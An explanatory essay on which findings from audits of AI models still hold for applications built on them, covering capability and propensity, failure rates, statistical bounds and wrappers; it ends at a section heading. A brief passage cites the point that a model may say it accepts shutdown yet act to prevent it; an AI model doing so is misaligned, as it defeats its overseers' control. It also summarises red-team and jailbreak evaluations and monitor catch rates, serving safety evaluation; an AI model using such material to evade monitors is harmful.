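# Which findings from a model audit still hold for applications built on the model

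## What does an audit of a model examine, and what does an application add?

Before a company releases a large artificial intelligence (AI) model, its own staff and often outside specialists examine it. They measure what the model can do, how often it gives harmful or false answers, and how easily a determined user can get around its refusals. Other companies then build products on the model, such as tutoring programs, coding assistants and help desks. Examining the model again for every product would be slow and expensive, so builders, customers and regulators have good reason to rely on the existing results. But the examiners tested the model in only a few set-ups. Whether a result also holds for a product they never saw must be inferred, and the answer differs from one result to another.

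*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing broadly as systematically and independently gathering and weighing evidence about an entity, then reporting to the people concerned. In a model-level audit, the entity is a model, and the auditor usually has direct access to it and examines it apart from any one product. An application is a product that uses a model for a particular purpose, and it includes everything its builder has placed around the model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction between models, as components independent of deployment, and systems, as models situated in a context of use.

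### From a model to an application

Most of the models at issue are large language models, which consist of a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer adjusts the weights during training until the model continues text well, then trains it further to follow instructions and decline some requests. After that, the weights usually stay fixed. The model takes in text and outputs a continuation. On its own, it keeps nothing from one call to the next and cannot open a file or send an e-mail.

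Suppose a company builds an IT-support assistant for its employees. It writes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. It adds retrieval, which fetches internal documents and places them in the model's input, and two tools, one for resetting accounts and one for running scripts. A memory stores notes from earlier conversations. Filters, which are separate programs and often small models themselves, inspect the inputs and outputs. Users bring their own requests and their own habits of trust. The software that connects these parts is the scaffold, which some engineers call a harness. It calls the model, gives it context, carries out its requests and determines when to stop.

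Suppose an employee writes that she is locked out of her account. A filter checks the message. The scaffold searches the company's documents for passages on lockouts and joins the system prompt, the stored notes, the passages and the message into one long input. The model continues this text, and the continuation may be a tool call, which is a structured request that other software carries out. The scaffold checks the request against the permissions that the company has granted, performs the reset, adds the outcome to the input and calls the model again. This loop may run many times before an output filter passes a final answer to the employee.

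Most of the model's input on this path comes from neither the user nor any auditor's test set. The effect of its output depends on permissions outside the model, so text that does nothing in a test can reset a real account in the product.

A configuration is the model version together with its instructions, settings, tools, documents, filters and context of use. Every audit tests some configuration, even if it is only the simplest one, a plain interface with no system prompt. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) treats the model as something to evaluate separately from the applications that "specialize or restrict" its behavior. That phrase is close to the restriction assumption, the common belief that an application can do nothing its bare model could not do.

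### Governance, model and application audits

Earlier AI audits mostly examined systems with one purpose, such as screening job applicants or reading medical images. This approach doesn't fit large language models, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it. Mökander and colleagues therefore proposed three audits, each examining a different object with a different degree of access.

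| Audit | What it examines | Access the auditor needs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, incentives and management systems | Highest: premises, staff, documents, training data and objectives | A full report to the developer's management, with selected evidence for regulators and application builders |
| Model | Capabilities and limitations after initial training, before adaptation to any use | Medium: the technical system as the developer has it, including its parameters | Results that guide redesign, and an account of limitations for outside builders |
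| Application | Whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the model's intended uses, and how the product affects people and the environment | Low: often inputs and outputs plus published documents | Public results, at least in summary, and logs of effects over time |

The scheme depends on the connections between its governance, model and application audits. A model audit produces a list of the model's limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the application's builder took account of them. The model's developer receives logs from applications and uses them to revise the model and its documentation. Governance auditors check that the developer has a working way to receive this feedback.

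Deciding what to measure in a model is hard when nobody yet knows its uses. An auditor can inspect an intrinsic characteristic, such as the completeness of the training data, or test the model on many plausible uses and combine the scores. Mökander and colleagues ask auditors to choose characteristics that are socially and ethically relevant, measurable with existing tools, and "predictably transferable", meaning that they affect the nature of downstream applications. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, security of the training data and truthfulness.

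A characteristic that affects every application may still take a different value in each, as several of the paper's cases show, so a model audit's finding about it may not be reusable. TruthfulQA measures the percentage of truthful answers to 817 questions from 38 subject areas, but a high score does not imply truthful answers in a specialised field. An auditor with the training data can measure how much of it a model has memorised, but only an application audit can assess the risk that the model correctly infers something sensitive about a user. Discrimination is harder still to assess, because what counts as unjust varies with context and jurisdiction, and a model audit can at most expose causes such as skewed training data.

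Mökander and colleagues would require all developers to undergo governance and model audits but would use application audits more selectively. Many applications would therefore have no audit of their own, and an auditor who did examine one would often lack the access to repeat the model's tests in depth. People would then rely heavily on model-level findings to judge products that nobody had tested. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) finds that current audits still centre on the two technical levels, examining the capabilities of general models and applications adapted to a field.

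### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way in given circumstances. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based a testing programme for harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths on this distinction. They proposed "dangerous capability evaluations" to test what a model could do and "alignment evaluations" to test whether it would tend to use its capabilities harmfully. Because a model with no tendency to cause harm may still help a malicious user, they suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it fails to behave as intended.

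A capability test can underestimate a model if the testers don't find the right way to prompt it. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance elicitation. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning could significantly improve its performance. A propensity test can give accurate results for the situations it covers but cover too few of them. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a model may say in conversation that it does not object to being shut down, but this is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

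They also recommended testing models both with and without external tools, other models and output filters. They acknowledged that even this testing is limited, because a model might later use as a tool another model that did not exist at the time of the evaluation.

### The dispute over whether safety belongs to the model

Some critics doubt that a model-level audit can establish much about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model alone, because safety depends on where and how people deploy it. Their main example is phishing e-mails, which lure people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text of such an e-mail may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, because the harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model has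 no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing e-mails would therefore have to refuse to write e-mails in general, including ordinary marketing. The same reasoning covers disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. In both cases, the adversary withholds the facts the model would need to judge the request.

The two computer scientists make a narrower argument than their title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to bias, accidents and adversarial inputs. They make exceptions for the reproduction of memorised copyrighted text and for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They also grant that studying models makes sense where the harm comes from people relying on wrong answers, for instance about elections.

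In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it is deployed, and that blanket statements for either side do not help. Cullen is addressing where one should intervene, which is a slightly different question from Narayanan and Kapoor's, where one can judge safety. A developer may sensibly train a model to refuse certain requests even if a hospital or a bank can learn little about the safety of its own product from the model's refusal rate.

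Although context matters, auditing only the finished system would leave a gap, as Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. It can establish whether staff would detect a jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's refusals) but not how often jailbreaks succeed, so it "cannot quantify the underlying level of model risk" that the controls must handle.

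The number of harmful outputs that reach users depends on the model as well as the monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs and users send 1,000 harmful requests. If the model complies with 2% of them, it produces 20 harmful outputs and 2 get through. If it complies with 20%, it produces 200 and 20 get through. An audit of the monitor alone would measure the same 90% catch rate in both cases.

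Gomez and colleagues also stress that model-level evidence goes out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and model versions keep changing. Nor does this evidence cover faults that begin outside the model. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) lists data, preprocessing, other software components, output controls and workflows as places where a deployed system can fail even when its model is robust. The more defensible position is therefore that each level supplies evidence the other lacks. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends that evaluators tie every claim to the level at which they collected the evidence.

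### One model in two products

On September 1, 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published test results for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has added safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) also reported this split in access. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, which scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. A firm not cleared to use Mythos 5.1 directly can therefore still use an application that runs on it.

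Findings about these products can seem contradictory and still all be true. In one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) in 245 of 250 trials. An outside firm spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and obtained no complete working exploit from it alone. The tasks differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the safeguards, but it does show that knowing only the underlying weights is not enough to predict which result to expect.

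A system prompt alone can change a result. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in seven languages and measured the share of responses that did not assist the harm. Through the API, with no system prompt, the share was 94.67%. On claude.ai, with a near-final version of the product's system prompt, it was 99.53%. Both figures exclude the other safeguards that run in production. Harmful responses therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from none to 0.34%.

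Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored lower than Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5, but on claude.ai it scored higher. Opus 5 scored 96.34% without a system prompt and 98.54% on claude.ai. A buyer who compared only the scores without a system prompt would have chosen the model that scored lower on claude.ai.

Filters can also change which model answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. An audit of Fable 5's weights would not have examined the model that answered those requests.

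### Four findings about the IT-support model

The invented company with the IT-support assistant did not train its own model. It bought access to one whose model-level audit reports four findings:

- The model failed every long network-intrusion task.
- It answered 92% of questions from IT certification exams correctly.
- It complied with 2% of harmful requests in chat.
- It disclosed personal data in 0 of 3,000 test prompts.

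The company wants to conclude from four audit results that its assistant cannot break into a network, will give employees sound technical answers, will rarely comply with a harmful request and will not reveal personal records. The intrusion and certification results concern capability, while the other two concern propensity. The four also differ in logical form, so no single argument can show that they all hold for the assistant. The auditors did not test any configuration that included the company's documents, account-reset tool or scripts.

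## What kinds of claim do audits make, and what does each need in order to carry over?

An audit finding carries over to an application if the evidence about the model still justifies it there. How much a builder may change before that justification fails depends on what the finding claims. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues offer a compact way to set out the problem. They write the behaviour of a deployed product as a function of three things:

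B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour and M is the model's weights. S is the scaffold, which here includes the prompt, memory, retrieval, tools and user interface. C is the context, meaning the users, the field of work and the oversight arrangements.

### Why the model alone does not settle the behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two clinical products built on one model. The direct product passes each question to the model and returns its first answer. The cautious product has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the direct product answers without asking for more information, while the cautious one points out what is missing and makes no recommendation until the user supplies it. Because the weights are identical, a test of the weights alone would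 give both products the same result.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence and assumptions determine its value. Here the same evidence about M fits two different values of B, so M alone does not identify B. Inferring B from M requires that S and C stay fixed or make no difference, and neither is usually true of a real product.

The argument correctly rules out calculating B from M, but M may still set limits on B. Suppose the company with the IT-support assistant had added only a filter that blocks some answers. The company could not calculate the new compliance rate from the audit's 2%, but it would know that the rate on the same requests was between 0 and 2%. A company that wants to reuse a finding should therefore ask which bounds still hold for its application.

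Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a stricter rule, which ties each claim to its own level of evidence (training, single responses, whole interactions or deployments). This rule is safe, but it discards useful evidence. If a model wrote a working exploit in an audit, for example, that is already some evidence about what products built on the model could produce.

Every audit tests a particular configuration, so the auditor observes f(M, S₀, C₀), where S₀ and C₀ are the auditor's own scaffold and context. Reusing a finding means applying it to a different configuration, and five common kinds of claim differ in how much the configuration can change before the finding no longer carries over.

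| Claim | What the auditor observed | What the claim needs in order to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| "It can" | Success in at least one configuration | The application leaves the route to that success open |
| "It cannot" | Failure in every configuration tried | The tested configurations include or exceed the application's |
| "It does so at rate p" | An average over a set of requests | The same system and the same mix of requests |
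| "A is safer than B" | A difference between two models in one set-up | The scaffold does not affect A and B differently |
| "We saw none" | No cases in n trials | The same system and mix, and even then only an upper limit on the rate carries over |

### "It can" and "it cannot"

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the strength of this evidence for red-team evaluations, in which testers attack a model to provoke harmful output. If the testers' procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε. If ε is 1%, the odds rise a hundredfold.

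An audit's claim that a model can do something rests on a capability of the weights, which the application also uses. The claim therefore carries over if the model can still receive inputs like those that led to the success, use the same tools, take as many steps and get its output past any filter. A builder can block the capability on purpose by withdrawing a tool, or weaken it by accident. *DCAS* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that every fine-tuned model did worse on at least one scaffold that its training had not included.

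Even when the application leaves open the route the auditor used, a finding that the model can do something is weaker than what most builders want. The IT-support model answered 92% of certification questions correctly, so it can answer such questions. The claim that employees will usually get sound answers is about a rate, and it has stricter conditions. If a capability is dangerous, a builder who says that the application lacks it must show that every route to it is closed, and the auditor's success revealed only one.

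A finding that a model cannot do something is a claim about all configurations, but the auditor has tested only some. It carries over to an application if the auditor tested the application's own configuration, or one that gave the model at least as many tools and attempts, as much time and relevant information, and as skilful a prompt. The second case also assumes that the extra resources did not hinder the model.

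The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to whether a model completes a task. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent try. A test that allows one try will record a failure 95 times in 100. An application that keeps trying, and can recognise success, will complete the task within 30 tries with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Published tests allow different numbers of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that scored each challenge over 30 attempts and a Google report on Gemini that allowed between 5 and 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. The length of each attempt also matters. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which performance was still rising at 50 million tokens (the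 word fragments that a model processes).

The model behind the IT-support assistant failed every long network-intrusion task in the audit. But the assistant can run scripts and read internal documents, some of which may describe the company's network. The finding carries over to the assistant only if the auditors tested the model with at least comparable tools and information.

### "It does so at rate p"

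A rate is an average over requests. Sort the requests into kinds, and let q stand for each kind's share of the total and r for the failure rate within that kind. The overall rate is then

p = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …

The rate can change because a different mix of requests changes the shares, or because a new prompt, tool or filter in the system changes the failure rates within the kinds. Both can happen at once.

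If only the mix of requests changes, the overall failure rate can rise or fall by at most the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. This distance is the total share that some kinds of request gain, which equals the share that others lose. Because failure rates lie between 0% and 100%, the largest rise occurs when every request in the gained share fails and every request in the lost share would have succeeded. The largest fall occurs in the opposite case.

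Suppose auditors test the finished assistant, retrieval included, and find that it fails on 1% of direct requests and 11% of requests that arrive through documents. In the audit, 90% of requests are direct and 10% come through documents. At the company, 20% are direct and 80% come through documents.

- Audit: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%
- Company: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 11% = 9%

The assistant fails four and a half times as often, even though nobody has changed it. The total variation distance is half of 0.7 + 0.7, or 0.7, so under the rule its failure rate could change by up to 70 percentage points, and it actually changes by 7.

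For rare failures, the general bound is too loose to be much use by itself, but a little more information tightens it a great deal. If the company knows that every kind of request has a failure rate between 1% and 11%, it can multiply the distance by that 10-point gap to get a bound of 7 points, which is the exact change in this example. If it knows only the 2% average and the two sets of shares, it can still work out that document requests have become eight times as common. The new rate is therefore between about 0.4%, if document requests caused none of the failures, and 16% (8 × 2%), if they caused all of them. If an audit report gives the failure rate for each kind of request, readers can calculate the new rate directly from their own shares.

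If the system changes, no such bound exists. The failure rate within each kind of request may take any value, so the overall rate may go from 2% to 0% or 100% on the same requests. A system prompt alone can change the rate a lot, as it did in Anthropic's multilingual test. To set a bound again, we need to know something about how the change works, for example that a filter can only remove answers.

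The mix of requests and the system are often hard to separate, because the system partly shapes the requests it receives. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended conversation, where what a user types next depends on the interface and on the model's last reply. One can always write down a probability distribution over possible inputs, but it may not describe real use well. It is more likely to do so for a narrow, well-defined workflow. The same article recommends that regulators require a performance claim to state explicitly which tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions it covers.

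Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, estimated how much each kind of change contributed in one case. They reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models to work out what medical condition a described patient might have. Given complete, doctor-written descriptions in a single prompt, the models named the condition 95% of the time. With single prompts written by patients, the figure was 83%, so the change in requests lowered it by 12 points. It fell a further 19 points, to 64%, when the exchange became a conversation. Real users working with the models reached only 34%, no better than people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute this last 30-point drop to what happened beyond the conversation, above all to how people turned advice into decisions.

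Only the 12-point loss resembles a change in the mix of prompts alone, and reweighting the original test could have predicted it only if the test had included prompts written by patients. The split is approximate because changing the conditions in a different order could divide the loss differently. Raman and colleagues also do not expect the numbers to hold elsewhere. Still, about half of the loss came from the users' side, which no test of the model's answers would have measured.

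### "A is safer than B"

If an application changes two models' failure rates by the same amount, an audit's comparison of the models still holds, even though the rates it measured do not. Suppose model A fails on 2% of requests and model B on 4%. If the company's scaffold adds 3 points to each, the rates become 5% and 7%, and A is still safer. But if the scaffold adds 5 points to A and only 1 to B, the rates become 7% and 5%, and B is now safer.

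Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how often scaffolds have such specific effects. They analysed 29,923 runs of AI agents on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and split the variation in the results into parts due to models, scaffolds, tasks and their combinations. From these parts they calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. A value near 1 means the ranking should hold under new test conditions.

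Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves across scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement was 0.852 on the benchmark CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation. So a leaderboard may be an excellent guide to the exact combinations it lists but a poor one for buyers who use their own scaffold.

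Running more tests of the same kind helps little. Extra tasks average out the luck of which tasks the evaluator chose, but each one repeats any advantage the scaffold gives a particular model. On Online-Mind2Web, unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing with more scaffolds addresses this problem. These estimates are rough because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, and the uncertainty range for the 0.151 figure runs from 0.004 to 0.577. They also measure task success, and a ranking by safety could be more or less stable.

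Some evidence suggests that safety-related behaviour can have the same problem. The claude.ai system prompt reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. When Vishwarupe and colleagues gave several models the same instruction to help users check answers, one model improved sharply and another did not improve at all.

A change in the mix of requests can also reverse a comparison, even if the scaffold affects both models equally. Suppose A fails on 1% of direct requests and 11% of document requests, as before, and B fails on 3% of both. On the audit's 90/10 mix, A fails 2% of the time and B 3%. On the company's 20/80 mix, A fails 9% of the time and B still 3%. A is certain to stay ahead under any mix only if it does better on every kind of request that the application will receive.

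### "We saw none"

The auditors of the IT-support model recorded no disclosure of personal data in 3,000 test prompts. This result puts an upper limit on the disclosure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero, because a disclosure that happens once in 10,000 requests would usually not appear in a test of that size.

If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no cases in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

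(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.1%

If the true rate were higher than that, the auditors would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. *CORE-RL* (2026) uses the same formula to certify automated control policies, where 45 trials without a failure support an upper limit of 5% on the failure rate at 90% confidence. The rule of three approximates the 95% confidence limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials, which gives 0.1% for the audit's 3,000 trials. This shortcut has long been used in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how medical researchers urged colleagues to report an upper limit for complications that had not yet occurred.

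*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying failure rates by the volume of use. At 50,000 requests a day, a limit of 0.1% means the audit can't rule out 50 disclosures a day, though the true number may well be zero.

This limit holds only if the 3,000 prompts were independent trials. If they were ten rewordings each of 300 questions, and the rewordings always gave the same result, the auditors had only 300 independent trials. The limit would be 1%, or about 500 cases a day. A published figure of "0%" may not mean zero cases either, because 14 cases in 3,000 also round down to 0%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* adds that a count can be interpreted only with the rule for choosing the trials, the behaviour sought and the standard of error.

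Kaur gives a formula for how far such a result should change anyone's mind. When the choice is between a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a rate half as high, 3,000 clean trials shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about four and a half, which is useful evidence. The same trials shift the odds by less than 2% when the choice is between 1 in 100,000 and half that. Yet at 50,000 requests a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means about one disclosure every two days.

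A larger test can help, but for very rare harms the necessary size soon becomes impractical. Kaur points to a better option, a test that separates safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. If a skilled attack would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed attack divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. These percentages are illustrative, and testers seldom know the real ones.

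Another approach gets more information from each harmless answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that the model would produce the harmful behaviour in response to each test query. This probability may be small but positive even if the answer a tester sees is harmless. They took the ten highest probabilities and found that, after a logarithmic transformation, these followed a nearly straight line as the number of queries grew. They then extended the line to forecast the risk for a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

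All these methods assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption. It also underlies the basic procedure in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), which testers use to decide when a new kind of failure is unlikely enough that they can stop testing. The assumption is doubtful for the IT-support assistant, which will have employees' files in its input. If the auditors' prompts contained no personal records, the model could disclose little beyond what it had memorised in training. Three thousand trials without a disclosure would then put no limit on how often the assistant will reveal what is in those files.

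### Transportability

The conditions for rates, comparisons and zero counts all depend on what stays the same between two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim developed a general theory of this problem for experiments in medicine and social science. *External Validity* (2014) defines transportability as a licence to transfer a causal effect found by experiment to a new population in which researchers can only observe. Pearl and Bareinboim remark that scientists usually discuss such transfers by listing threats, or reasons why a result might not hold. A list of threats doesn't establish when a transfer is justified. Establishing that requires explicit assumptions, which invite criticism, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

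Their opening example is a treatment tested in Los Angeles that a researcher wants to assess for New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researcher can take the age-specific effects from the Los Angeles trial and weight them by the ages of New Yorkers. In their notation:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means the experimenter sets the treatment to x, z is age, the sum runs over all ages, and the asterisk marks New York. The 9% in the request-mix example came from the same calculation, with the assistant as the treatment, failure as the outcome, and how the request arrived in place of age.

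The formula works only if z is the right variable. In a second example, the researcher has recorded language proficiency, which does not alter the treatment's effect but does vary with age, and finds that proficiency differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result applies without adjustment if New Yorkers are the same ages but learn languages younger, and needs adjusting if their ages differ. The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researcher cannot determine from the data which one holds. An auditor could also choose the wrong variable by sorting requests by length. If long requests failed in the audit because they contained pasted documents, and the company's long requests are mostly chat histories, weighting by length will give the wrong failure rate.

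Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask the researcher to draw a diagram of what causes what, and to mark every variable whose causes may work differently in the new setting. Leaving a variable unmarked is a substantive claim that its causes work the same way in both settings. Given the diagram, fixed rules determine whether the effect in the new setting can be calculated and which measurements that requires. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm for making this decision. If the researcher has to mark every variable, the experiment contributes nothing and the work must start again.

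The theory therefore requires knowing where two settings differ and through what mechanism, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit is more than an ordinary causal analysis requires. It also addresses whether one can calculate the exact effect. If not, it may still be possible to bound the effect.

Someone who reuses an AI audit knows that, with the same weights and sampling settings, the model gives any particular input the same range of responses, with the same probabilities, in the audit and in the application. One can treat a new system prompt or retrieved document as a change in the mix of inputs and apply the total variation bound, but the bound places no limit on the IT-support assistant's failure rate. Every input to the assistant begins with a system prompt that the auditors never used, so the two sets of complete inputs do not overlap and the distance between them is 1. To learn anything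 from the audit, the company must group inputs into broader kinds, such as direct requests and document requests, and assume that the failure rate within each kind is the same in both settings, which identical weights do not guarantee.

Researchers have only begun to apply the theory to language models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses it to examine whether an internal adjustment that makes a model more honest on some prompts would also do so on other prompts, in other models or after deployment. The paper notes that interpretability research (the study of models' inner workings) has mostly not adopted the theory's tools.

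*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to test one such assumption with data. Its method uses answers from one model set-up to learn how to predict an expensive, trusted quality score from a cheap one. To check whether the prediction holds for another set-up, evaluators collect some trusted scores there and test whether the average error is zero. The prediction passed for three set-ups, including one with a changed prompt. For a fourth, deliberately unhelpful set-up, the trusted scores averaged 0.31 below the predictions. If the check fails, evaluators must either refit the prediction with data from the new set-up or make no claim about that set-up's absolute score.

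## Does wrapping a model only restrict what it can do?

If an application could do nothing that its bare model could not, the IT-support company could skip most of this work. It would only have to read the audit and decide whether it could accept the worst results. This restriction assumption is somewhat plausible, because many of the things builders add do restrict the model. A system prompt confines it to one subject, a filter blocks some answers, and a permission list limits its tools. There is also a valid argument for the assumption, and some applications meet the argument's main condition.

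### The argument for the assumption

The wrapper is everything a builder puts around a model. The argument compares the application with a person who has direct access to the model and does the wrapper's work by hand.

1. The application answers a request by running a procedure, which makes one or more calls to the model, processes the answers and returns a final output.
2. The person with direct access runs the same procedure. She types the same inputs, uses the same settings and processes the answers in the same way.
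3. Because the weights and settings are identical, each call gives her the same range of answers with the same probabilities.
4. She can therefore obtain every output that the application can give.

So if nobody with direct access to the model could ever obtain a certain output, no user of the application can either. This assumes the reproduction condition, that a user of the bare model could do everything the wrapper does.

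A fixed system prompt meets this condition, since she can type the same words before her request. An output filter that shows an answer if it passes a check, and a standard refusal otherwise, also meets it if the check needs only the answer, because she can then apply the check herself. An application that adds only a fixed prompt and such a filter to its model is therefore a true restriction of that model.

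The auditors must also have had at least as much access to the model as the builder has. If they used a public chat page, but the builder can write the system prompt, change the sampling settings or use a version with fewer safeguards, the builder can do things the auditors could not. For example, someone limited to the public Fable 5.1 could not reproduce what Claude Security does with Mythos 5.1.

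The argument is valid but applies to few findings, because it transfers claims that something never happens, and few such claims about a language model's text are strictly true. At each step, the model assigns a nonzero probability to every possible next token. Unless the settings cut off the least likely tokens, any text has some chance of appearing, however tiny, so the bare model's possible outputs already include every harmful text. An audit can support a stronger "never" claim about actions, since a bare model cannot reset an account. But the company adds a tool that resets accounts, and this breaks the reproduction condition.

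### Why rates can rise when outputs are removed

Builders usually care how often something happens, and they can't work that out from the argument, even if the wrapper only removes outputs.

Suppose someone sends a model the same request many times. The model asks a clarifying question 80% of the time, refuses 18% of the time and complies harmfully 2% of the time. A builder wants an assistant that works overnight, when nobody is there to answer questions. The wrapper therefore discards every clarifying question and calls the model again until it gets something else. Only refusals and harmful answers remain, in the same ratio of 18 to 2, so the harmful share is

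2 / (18 + 2) = 10%

The application can produce only two of the bare model's three kinds of output, but it does harm five times as often.

The increase comes from the retries. If the wrapper had replaced each clarifying question with a fixed apology, the harmful share would have stayed at 2%, as with any filter that only blocks answers. A system prompt that forbids questions, by contrast, changes the model's input, so the old figures set no limit on the new rate.

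Retries can increase the rate of harmful answers only by a limited amount. If the wrapper keeps a fraction k of the model's answers to a request, retrying multiplies the probability of each kept answer by 1/k. If 2% of the model's answers to a request are harmful, a wrapper that discards 5% of the answers can raise that rate to about 2.1% at most, and one that discards 80% can raise it to 10% at most.

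A builder has to apply this limit to each kind of request separately, because averages can mislead. Suppose the rates of 80% questions, 18% refusals and 2% harmful compliance are averages over two equally common kinds of request. The model answers vague requests with a question 98% of the time and complies harmfully in the other 2%. It answers suspicious requests with a question 62% of the time, a refusal 36% and harmful compliance 2%. After retries, the harmful share is 100% for vague requests and about 5% for suspicious ones, or about 53% overall. If every request had the average rates, the harmful share would be 10%. If an audit report gave only the averages, a reader could not tell which case applied.

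### Properties of one run and of many

Computer security researchers faced the same problem before anyone built products on language models. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) represents a system as the set of all its possible runs, where each run is a sequence of states. Some requirements, which the paper calls trace properties, apply to each run separately, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. If every run of a system meets such a requirement, the system still meets it after some runs are removed.

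A hyperproperty is a requirement on the set of runs as a whole, and removing runs can violate it. For example, suppose a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Someone who sees a 1 can't be sure of the secret, because the program could have output a 1 whatever the secret was. If a programmer removes the first two options, the program always outputs the secret. Every remaining run was allowed before, but the possible outputs now depend on the secret, which the security policy forbids.

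Average response time is another of their examples. Suppose nine runs take half a second each and one takes four seconds. The average is 0.85 seconds, which meets a target of one second. Removing five of the fast runs raises the average to 1.2 seconds, although no run has become slower. A rate of harmful answers is also an average over runs, so it can rise for the same reason when a wrapper removes harmless runs.

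Removing runs from a system preserves some hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider show that these are exactly the ones that hold for every subset of a set of runs whenever they hold for the set itself. One example is the requirement that a system look the same to every member of the public who starts from the same visible situation. Violating it takes two runs that look the same at the start and then visibly differ, and deleting runs cannot create such a pair.

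Other harms arise only when the outputs of several runs are combined. Clarkson and Schneider describe a secret split into shares, so that anyone who collects all of them can reconstruct it. A run that reveals one share may be harmless. An application that stores past outputs and shows them together could reveal the whole secret, even though an auditor who judged each output separately would find nothing wrong.

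### A privacy guarantee that survives, and a filter that defeats it

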